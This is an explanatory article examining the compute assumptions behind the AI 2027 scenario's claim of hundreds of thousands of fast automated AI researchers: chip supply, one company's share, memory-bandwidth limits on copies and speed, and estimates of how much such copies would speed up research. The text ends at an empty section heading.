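# AI 2027's estimate of hundreds of thousands of automated AI researchers

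## What does AI 2027 claim, and how much computing power does it assume?

*AI 2027* is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, released it in April 2025. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had worked in AI safety research and policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The authors chose 2027 because it was roughly their single most likely year, though their median estimates were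 somewhat later.

Much of the story in AI 2027 depends on how many AI researchers the company OpenBrain can run, and how fast. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 model, which AI 2027 treats as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than normal. By September, it runs 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, at about 50 times human thinking speed.

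A copy here is one running stream of a model's work. Many copies can share one set of loaded weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so 200,000 copies do not require 200,000 separate installations. Models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. AI 2027 sets human thinking speed at 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens. Thirty times human speed is 300 words a second, and 50 times is 500. This is a convention for comparing speeds and does not measure the quality of the thinking.

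AI 2027 uses milestones to describe the quality of its agents. Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", which means it can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. Agent-4 meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments.

Whether a company could run that many copies depends first on how many chips it has. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimates the world's stock of AI chips, then the share that one company can use, then the part of that share that goes to running AI researchers. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that most of this work came early and that the team more or less carried the numbers over into the story.

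Dean counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, so a newer chip that does twice as many calculations a second counts as two. The unit suits training, but the speed of a chip's memory matters more for running models, and Dean switches units when he estimates the number of copies.

### The world's stock of chips

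Dean starts from 10 million H100e worldwide in March 2025 and projects 100 million by December 2027, growing about 2.25x a year. He gets that rate by multiplying a 1.35x yearly improvement in chips by a 1.65x yearly increase in chip production, measured by chip area.

The first rate, 1.35 times a year, is a historical trend from the research group Epoch AI. Dean checks it against Nvidia's planned Rubin chip, which he expected to arrive about three years after the H100 and do six times as many calculations. Rubin also has about 2.4 times the silicon area, which uses up more manufacturing capacity, so the gain per unit of area is about 2.5 times. The trend compounds to almost exactly that over three years.

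For the second rate, Dean looks for the bottleneck in manufacturing and finds it in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor. Silicon wafers are a looser limit, because AI chips took up only about 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027 even if output doubled every year. Dean expected raw capacity for memory and packaging to double each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make.

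Dean assumes, as in the story, that AI companies will be using AI to design their own specialized chips by 2027. For that year, Dean therefore raises the performance of the average new chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100. This adds about 9% to that year's output, so it has little effect on the estimate.

Dean labels his production forecast "uncertain but informed", and so far it looks slightly low if anything. He projected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, while Dean also weights by the number of bits, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that this choice rarely changes how chips compare,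 so the units are close enough to compare.

Computing power has also grown faster than Dean's forecast requires. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the factor was about six. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the whole stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025, the stock needs to grow by a factor of only 2.24 a year to reach 100 million by Dean's date, and at 2.6 it would reach about 135 million. Counting only running chips lowers the starting point to 16 million and raises the required factor to 2.5, just under the reported 2.6.

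The main risk to this step is a slowdown. Epoch AI sees some signs of one, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, which had not appeared in Nvidia's reported sales by July 2026. Money could also run short. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, a level Dean had tentatively projected for 2027. It sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing that fast afterwards.

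### One company's share

Most of the companies that own AI chips don't build the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of what they use, so Dean tracks users separately from owners. He estimates that OpenAI was using about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or about 5% of the world total. He projects that the leading company's share will reach 15 to 20% by the end of 2027, as investors build data centers for it and it starts to build its own.

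If the leading company's share grows 1.5 times a year and the world stock grows 2.25 times, the company's computing power grows about 3.4 times a year. In Dean's table, the company uses an average of 1 million H100e in 2025, 4 million in 2026, 7 million in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the last quarter. He also calls this part "uncertain but informed", but notes that the idea of a single leader is especially uncertain and that the projection can be read as describing any of the top one to three companies.

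The forecast for 2025 was close. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI grew from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million). That fits an average of about 1 million over the year. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million (possibly 1 to 2.5 million), and Anthropic about 1.19 million. OpenAI's total was about 9% of all chips sold, or 10 to 15% of those in operation. Dean's table lists 9% for the months around the end of 2025.

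The evidence for 2026 is mostly about spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing this year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Dean's tables have $30 to $40 billion for the leading company. Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Some of this money has gone into higher prices, as the hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Even so, Epoch AI expected in May that OpenAI and Anthropic would grow their computing power about fourfold over the year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e at the end of December, the amount Dean's forecast requires for early 2027.

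Getting from there to 15 million by the end of 2027 requires another doubling within the year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Dean estimates about 10 gigawatts for the leading company. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts with chips no more efficient than those of 2025, it would have about 11 million H100e. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 15 million is achievable, provided the data centers open on time.

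*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found compute growth "mostly on pace", while its measures taken together were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. A possible exception to the compute finding was the largest single training run. As of February 2026, the group believed, with wide uncertainty, that no company had used substantially more computing power to train a model than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. This matters less for the compute budget, which is a share of the company's total computing power, than for the size of the model that each copy runs.

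AI 2027 overestimated how far ahead one company would be. It puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but when the AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it put the real lead at zero to two months. Lifland told AXRP that a team that had guessed how evenly computing power would spread should also have foreseen a close race. The story took shape in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and changing it later would have meant rewriting everything that followed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20% of the world's operating chips at the end of 2025. Dean expects one company to have that share two years later.

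This weakens the estimate less than it might seem to, because the number of copies a company can run depends on how many chips it has, not on how many its rivals have. Dean's illustration already divided computing power among several companies, with OpenAI holding 20% of the world's total at the end of 2027, Google's AI developers 16%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%. The main difficulty is that several well-funded companies are now bidding for the same chips, which makes it harder, though still possible, for any of them to double its share. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and their computing power grows a third faster than the world's. Counting from May 2026, they would hold nearly a third of the total by the end of 2027, or about 16% each if they split it evenly.

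### Six percent for the AI researchers

The last step is the weakest. Dean divides the leading company's computing power as follows, in percent:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Generating training data | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
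| Monitoring AI systems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Six percent of 7 million H100e is 420,000, which Dean rounds to 400,000. Six percent of 15 million is 900,000, which he rounds up to 1 million. He derives the number of copies from these two amounts.

The share stops at 6%, despite the value of AI researchers, because they also need chips to test their ideas. A researcher who thinks of a better training method has to train models with and without it to find out whether it works, and those experiments need the same hardware that runs the copies. Dean argues that with too many copies, the company would have plenty of research labor but too little computing power for experiments.

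Dean's figures suggest that point might come soon. In early 2027, experiments get 14% of 7 million H100e, or about 1 million, which is five for each of the scenario's 200,000 copies of Agent-3. For 2024, Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for experiments and assumes it had about 1,000 employees, or ten H100s per employee. Each copy of Agent-3 would therefore have half as much hardware for testing ideas as a human employee had, while working 30 times faster. So it makes sense that Dean's forecast for 2027 gives experiments a disproportionate share of the new chips.

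This supports some limit, but not 6% in particular. Dean gives no calculation that favors 6% over 3% or 12%, and the budget for copies is proportional to the percentage chosen. He calls the division of computing power "a best guess not an informed forecast" and says it depends far more than the earlier steps do on AI improving as fast as it does in the story.

The little that is known about real companies doesn't match Dean's starting point very well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. Dean assumed 30% for customers that year, falling to 13% by late 2027, and a company with about a billion users may find it hard to cut back that far. If it can't, it could still spare the 6%, but it would have less left for the experiments that make the copies useful.

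By contrast, Dean allots only 4% of computing power to experiments, while Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to them. Part of the difference is probably that Dean counts a lot of exploratory work under training runs and data generation. Even so, real AI companies seem to have far more computing power for experiments than his table suggests, so a company could run more copies before it ran short.

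No company has published the share of its computing power that it uses to run AI researchers. The closest figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor, or about one agent running around the clock per researcher. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

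Dean puts the share at 4% for 2026. That would be $2 billion of a $50 billion annual budget, or about $5.5 million a day. Spending that much would take about 9,000 researchers at the median rate, or 800 at the rate of the top tenth. OpenAI's cost of running the models is presumably below what it charges customers, which would lower the real share further. So OpenAI was probably under 4% in August, unless its heaviest users dominate the total. But Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the same customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

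## How do those chips become hundreds of thousands of fast copies?

Dean budgets 400,000 H100e for the leading company's AI researchers in early 2027. The company can use this compute to run fewer fast copies or more slow ones. The number of copies it can run at a given speed depends mostly on how quickly the chips can read their memory.

### Why more copies means slower copies

A language model writes one token at a time and has to finish each one before starting the next. For each token, the chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the processor and calculate with them. It also has to read the KV cache, a stored record of the earlier tokens that saves the model from processing them again. The processor usually finishes its calculations before the memory can deliver more data, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read each second, limits how fast the model writes.

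Copies that run together can share one reading of the weights, because the chip can add a token to every copy's text while the weights pass through. But each copy has its own cache, and the chip must read all the caches before any copy gets its next token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At the rack's full bandwidth, reading the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Each copy with about 8,500 tokens of context adds roughly 280 MB of cache, so 1,800 copies double the reading time.

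Dean does the same kind of calculation for a chip that did not exist yet. He expected the leading company to have its own chip for running models by 2027, with the computing power of 100 H100s, a bandwidth of 720 terabytes (TB) a second and 17.8 TB of memory. The budget of 400,000 H100e would equal 4,000 of these chips. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 TB at four bits each. Each copy works with 20,000 tokens of context on average, and its cache takes up 25 GB.

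Dean then works out two extremes for every 1,000 chips. In one, each chip holds the whole model and has 11 TB left for caches, enough for 440 copies, or 440,000 in total. Each chip must read 16 TB to produce one token for each of its copies, so each copy writes only 45 tokens a second, about three times human speed. In the other, the company spreads the model over each group of ten chips and runs only ten copies per group. This gives 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second, or about 100 times human speed. Together, the 1,000 fast copies write about a fifteenth as much text as the 440,000 slow ones.

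### The calculation behind the published figures

For early 2027, Dean settles on 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. He doesn't show the working for this combination, but a simple formula reproduces it:

speed = total bandwidth / (copies × cache + loaded models × weights)

The 4,000 chips have a total bandwidth of 2.88 million TB a second. The caches of 300,000 copies take up 7,500 TB and 1,000 loaded models take up another 5,000 TB, for a total of 12,500 TB. Dividing the bandwidth by this total gives about 230 tokens a second, which matches the published figure.

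This is a reconstruction of Dean's working. He doesn't say how many times the company loads the model, and 1,000 is the number that fits. But the same number also gives 288 tokens a second for the second quarter of 2027, where Dean has 290. For the last two quarters it comes within 7% of his figures, if the weights shrink as he expects and the cache stays at 25 GB. So the formula is probably close to what he did.

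The formula also makes it easy to see which inputs matter. Each row below changes only what it names, and keeps the number of copies at 300,000:

| Case | Tokens a second per copy | Times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's early-2027 inputs | 230 | 17 |
| Chips with half the bandwidth | 115 | 9 |
| 128,000 tokens of context | 54 | 4 |
| 200,000 tokens of context | 36 | 3 |
| Real-world bandwidth and delays | 51 | 4 |
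| The same, with a small model drafting ahead | 154 | 12 |

### How the inputs compare with 2026

The chip is probably Dean's most generous assumption. It has twice as much bandwidth for its computing power as an H100. By his own figures, Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 but only 2.2 times the bandwidth, so B200s with the computing power of 400,000 H100s would have less than half the bandwidth he assumes. He also prices his chip at $600,000, but at the prices in his table, enough of Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra chips to match its bandwidth would cost nearly $4 million.

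A company without such a chip could use a larger number of ordinary ones. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That is five times all the computing power Dean allots to AI researchers in early 2027. Hardware is also moving in the direction he expected. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 while its computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. Li's measure of capacity, explained in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and the links between chips. Nvidia reports that its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, is in full production.

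Some chips have far more bandwidth but very little memory. Cerebras makes processors the size of a silicon wafer, each of which can read 21,000 TB a second but holds only 44 GB. Dean's model would fill 114 of them, before counting any copy's cache. The caches of 200,000 copies would need over 110,000 more, which at $2 to $3 million each would cost more than $200 billion. This is presumably why *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, gives OpenBrain only a small number of such chips, to run a smaller group of AIs at up to about 2,000 tokens a second.

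Dean also assumes that chips read memory at their full rated speed. From 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, Epoch AI estimates that real systems reach only about 30% of that speed, partly because chips have to exchange data with each other. Each round of tokens also has a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds. With both corrections, Dean's figure falls from 230 tokens a second to 51.

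Speculative decoding makes up much of the difference. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes little longer than writing a single token. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples writing speed when bandwidth is the limit, which would bring Dean's copies back to about 150 tokens a second. But checking drafts takes extra computing power, and Dean's budget may not leave enough for it. If the model used all 10 trillion weights for every token, writing at his published rate would already take 86% of the chips' four-bit computing power, more than the roughly 65% that Epoch AI finds real systems achieve. Many large models now use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes this less of a problem.

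The delay matters most for the fastest copies. At 5 milliseconds a round, a copy can complete at most 200 rounds a second, however few others share its chips. With three tokens a round, that is 600 tokens a second, just under the 670 or so needed to run at 50 times human speed, as AI 2027 projects. To reach that speed, companies would need to shorten the delay or get more tokens from each round.

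Test results from 2026 are consistent with this. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, wrote 216 tokens a second, or 16 times human speed, for a single user on Nvidia's B300 chips. In another run, on the older B200, 64 simultaneous users each got 40 tokens a second.

Large numbers of copies are easier to get than fast ones. AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, measures how many agents a system can serve at once at set speeds, which range from 20 to 180 tokens a second according to Forkast. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, compared with 1.4 on the older H200. If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, Dean's budget would come to 160,000 of them, enough for about 9 million agents. But those agents would run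 a much smaller model than Dean's, possibly at little more than human speed, and agents in the recorded sessions stop writing whenever they use a tool.

Dean's 20,000 tokens of context now look low for agents, which keep rereading their instructions, files and earlier steps. Epoch AI uses 25,000 and 128,000 tokens in its two examples of agent work. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans, and that most of what agents process is text they have already seen. With 200,000 tokens of context, Dean's caches would take up 75,000 TB, more than the 71,000 TB of memory on all 4,000 chips. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations already force companies to move caches to slower kinds of memory.

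On the other hand, caches have become much smaller for the same amount of text. Dean assumes 1.25 MB per token, which already seems to include some compression, because his stated model dimensions would give ten times as much without it. Kimi K2.6 needs only about 35 KB per token, 36 times less. Even if a model ten times Kimi's size needed ten times the cache, 25 GB would hold about 70,000 tokens. Dean's assumptions of short contexts and large caches therefore partly offset each other, though not for agents that need hundreds of thousands of tokens.

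The model may also be smaller than Dean expected. He got 10 trillion weights by assuming a training run about 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and training runs have not grown that quickly. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both have far fewer than 10 trillion weights. With 2 trillion weights, a cache a third as large, and speculative decoding, 300,000 copies on Dean's chips would each write about 330 tokens a second, or about 25 times human speed, even after Epoch AI's corrections.

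### Why the project's own counts differ

The scenario and its supplements contain several combinations of copies and speed:

| Estimate | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Times human speed | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 17 | 69 million |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2027 | 200,000 | 400 | 30 | 80 million |
| AI Futures Project, September 2027 | 300,000 | 670 | 50 | 200 million |
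| Dean, late 2027 | 600,000 | 430 | 32 | 260 million |
| Dean's summary, end of 2027 | 1 million | 670 | 50 | 670 million |

The first two estimates are closer than they look. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the company has 10 million H100e and uses 5% of it for AI researchers, which would be 5,000 of Dean's chips instead of 4,000. With 200,000 copies and the same 1,000 loaded models, the formula gives 360 tokens a second, close to their 400. For September, when Dean expects 8,000 chips and a model half the original size, the formula gives 43 times human speed for the scenario's 300,000 copies, compared with "about 50x" in the scenario.

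The million copies in Dean's summary are harder to explain. By then the company has 10,000 of his chips, with a total bandwidth of 7.2 million TB a second. A million caches of 25 GB each would take 25,000 TB, so no copy could write more than 288 tokens a second even if reading the weights took no time. The summary's figures require more than twice that speed.

The summary's figure is possible on Dean's chips at full bandwidth, but only if the cache shrinks along with the model. Dean expects the most intelligent model to fall from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion by the end of 2027. If its depth and width shrank in the same proportion, the cache would fall to about 8.5 GB, and the formula would give about 750 tokens a second. Even then, the summary's figure implies 2.6 times as much text as Dean's table for the same quarter, and the table is the better guide to what his stated inputs support.

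### From copies to expert coders

AI 2027 counts its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 as 50,000 top coders, or four copies per coder. The copies think at 30 times human speed, but Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder by how quickly it finishes tasks, and they note that it doesn't have to write or think 30 times faster than a person. An agent could think faster than that and still take longer to finish a task, for instance because it makes mistakes or has to wait for programs to run.

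AI 2027 equates 200,000 copies of Agent-3 with 50,000 coders, which is possible because each coder can use several copies. A footnote describes each coder as a "scaffold", a program that divides a task among copies of Agent-3 or smaller specialized models. But the footnote puts the average at "roughly eight" copies per coder, which would turn 200,000 copies into 25,000 coders. The AI Futures Project doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the eight don't all run at the same time, or the two numbers come from different drafts.

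Neither four nor eight comes from a calculation or a test, so the number of coders is less certain than the number of copies. The choice matters less for the milestone, which requires 30 agents for every human researcher. OpenBrain could meet it with up to about 1,700 researchers if it had 50,000 coders, or up to about 830 if it had 25,000.

### Other estimates of the AI workforce

Later work by Epoch AI reaches similar numbers of copies using a different method. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027, estimates how many chips it could supply, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's most capable models, those agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Since agents can work 168 hours a week instead of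 40, this implies roughly 33 to 167 million agents running at once.

Dean's leading company has about 15% of the world's computing power at the end of 2027 and uses 6% of that for AI researchers, or 0.9% of the total. The same share of Li and Bye's agents would be 300,000 to 1.5 million, a range that includes both of Dean's figures for late 2027. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, Li and Bye estimate 1.9 billion agents worldwide, and 0.9% of those would be 17 million. But they count only working hours and don't require each agent to write 30 or 50 times faster than a person, so their estimate supports AI 2027's number of copies much better than its speeds.

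Li and Bye compare their result with the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has described. In an earlier, more specific forecast, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that once companies had human-level AI, they would have enough chips to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards to run them at more than ten times human speed. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of such estimates, quotes this figure before trying five methods of its own.

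Most of the gap between AI 2027's 200,000 copies and the forecast of a hundred million comes from what each forecast counts. At 30 times human speed, 200,000 copies do as much thinking as 6 million people, and they use only about 6% of OpenBrain's computing power. If OpenBrain used all of its chips this way, it would have the equivalent of 100 million people. The close match is partly luck, because it depends on AI 2027's convention that people think at 10 words a second. At 5 words a second, the same chips would count as 200 million people.

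## How much faster would research go with so many copies?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 50,000 superhuman coders in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders would make its research only about 5 times faster, and that superhuman AI researchers would make it about 25 times faster. They call these numbers AI R&D progress multipliers.

A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI help improves AI software as much as five weeks without it. Software here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable models. The multiplier excludes gains from adding chips, so overall AI progress speeds up by less. It also compares the two cases from the same starting point, so it doesn't account for whether discoveries get harder over time.

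### From 100 times faster coding to 5 times faster research

AI researchers repeatedly choose an experiment, code it, train one or more models, and interpret the results. Superhuman coders speed up the coding by at least 30 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this to about 100 times to account for the coders' number and skill. But models take as long to train as before, and humans still choose most of the experiments.

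If coding took up half of the loop and became 100 times faster, research would only go about twice as fast. To reach 5x this way, coding would have to take up 81% of the loop. Kokotajlo and Lifland get there by a different argument, which is that nearly free coding lets a company get more out of its chips. They estimate five effects:

| Effect | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Focusing compute on one project at a time | 1.5x to 3x |
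| Smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x |
| Less waste | 1.2x to 2x |
| Richer experiments | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Lack of diversity among the AIs | 0.8x to 1x |

The first effect is the largest. Companies normally divide their chips among several teams, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, a team with a fifth of the chips would go only 1.5 times faster if it got the rest. With superhuman coders, the team's next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended, so having all the chips might make it five times faster. The company could then use all its chips on its most promising project for a while.

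The coders could also find ways to run experiments at a smaller scale, catch bugs before they ruin a run, stop a run once the result is clear, and test several variables in one experiment. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, though, which would reduce the gain.

Multiplying the five effects gives a 5.8x speedup, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5x and call it a guess.

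### Three routes to 25x

Superhuman AI researchers also choose the experiments, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate their effect in three ways.

AI 2027 first extends the list above, adding up to 8x for the better decisions that come from having more researchers and up to 5x for having more skilled ones. Multiplying all the factors gives 417x, with a 90% interval of 130x to 1,900x. AI 2027 sets this estimate aside because it "feels too high".

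The second route is to start with the company's human researchers and suppose that they work 30 times faster. Their experiments don't run any faster, so they have a thirtieth as much computing power for experiments per hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a researcher with a tenth of the computing power would make progress at 40% of the normal rate. They extend this to 22% for a thirtieth, which gives a speedup of about 7x (22% of 30). Their formula, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), actually gives 26%, or nearly 8x, but using that figure would raise the final result only from 26x to about 29x.

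AI 2027 then multiplies by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because every AI would be as good as the company's best researcher. Finally, it cuts the result roughly in half because the AIs would be so alike. This gives 26x, with a 90% interval of 8x to 139x.

The 40% affects the result much more than the slip in the formula. An informal Twitter poll got 185 responses, but it asked about having ten times more compute, not ten times less. For ten times less, AI 2027 uses a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60%. It lowers this to 40% because researchers at leading companies depend more on compute. The adjustment is reasonable, but without it the 7x would be 14x. With the lowest answer in the poll, 20%, it would be about 3x.

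The third route uses interviews from a report co-written by Tom Davidson, who researches AI takeoff. The interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster AI would progress if each employee had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. The answers ranged from 1.5x to 20x and averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the average because only about half of AI progress comes from software, then multiply by 2.5 for skill, as before, to get 24x.

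The close agreement between the second and third routes is weaker support than it looks, because both use the same 2.5x for skill. That figure comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25x, and AI 2027 uses the square root, 2.5x, because real companies already have a mix of both. The third route also leaves out the loss from sameness. The interviewees had imagined copies of every employee, not of a single model, so the loss should apply here too and would bring 24x down to about 12x.

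The interviews also cast some doubt on the 5x for superhuman coders. When the same five people estimated each effect separately, their answers multiplied to about 14x, almost three times their direct answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiplied separate effects to get 5.8x. If their method overstates the total by the same factor, superhuman coders would only double the speed of research.

### Do experiments set the pace?

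Critics of AI 2027 tend to focus on experiments. Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* that researchers already have plenty of ideas and are limited by how many they can test. Engineers also spend much of their time on things other than code. Even if AI automated 80% of their work and made them five times as productive, he argues, research would speed up by much less than five times, because it also needs chips and data.

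Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a similar argument in an essay for Epoch AI. They expect that the need for experiments and data will stop a software-driven acceleration before it makes AI ten times more efficient. They also think AI research takes such a broad range of abilities that AI might automate it only after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies have unusually strong incentives to automate their own research, and good data for doing it.

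The shortage of compute matters less if extra researchers can make up for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether they can by estimating the elasticity of substitution from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity measures how far a company shifts from labor to compute when compute gets relatively cheaper. If it is above 1, extra labor can replace missing compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research speed no matter how many researchers a company has.

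Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers depending on how they measure compute. Raw compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much of it that its share of their research spending rose, which gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. But the number of experiments near the size of the leading models may matter more than raw compute. Those experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, and using them instead gives an estimate of -0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

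The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's step from 30x to 7x implicitly assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. The table below puts other values into Whitfill and Wu's formula. It keeps compute fixed and gives it a weight of 0.4, which matches Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption about a tenth of the compute:

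| Elasticity | Research speed with 30x labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2.4x | 2.5x |
| 1 | 7.7x | none |
| 2.58 | 15x | none |

So the whole disagreement is over where the elasticity lies between 0.5 and 1. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, also assumes an elasticity close to 1. Its preferred formula gives a 6.5x research speedup when labor is 30 times faster, and the alternatives it considers plausible give 3x to 11x.

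*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson also co-wrote, calls the evidence on compute mixed. The paper's open question is whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better research could improve those predictions. Davidson's earlier interviews are some evidence against a low ceiling on the speedup, since people who run such experiments for a living expected a 5x speedup on average without any extra compute, though one of the five answers was as low as 1.5x.

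AI 2027's main reply concerns research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. A researcher with five times better taste learns five times as much from the same chips, so better taste can make up for a shortage of compute in a way that faster coding can't. The eight acquaintances thought that taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times faster than a company of median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no reason why taste couldn't improve beyond the level of the best humans.

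They give the same answer to an objection from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If one step takes 10% of the time and AI can't speed it up, the whole process can't go more than ten times faster. That limit applies to research only if each round of the process produces only as much progress as before. Suppose half of researchers' time goes into running experiments, and AI can't shorten that. Research could still go more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments.

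That is a good reply for superhuman AI researchers, but it barely applies to superhuman coders, who mostly carry out experiments that humans have chosen. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the resulting worry that if the gains come from better judgment, they arrive only once AIs are already better researchers than people. He answers that faster work must help somewhat even before then, and that small gains add up.

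Lifland told AXRP that in the project's newer model, unlimited coding labor speeds up software progress by something like 15x if research taste and experiment compute stay fixed. The 5x speedup for superhuman coders is well within that limit, but the 25x speedup for superhuman AI researchers exceeds it and so depends on better research taste.

### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

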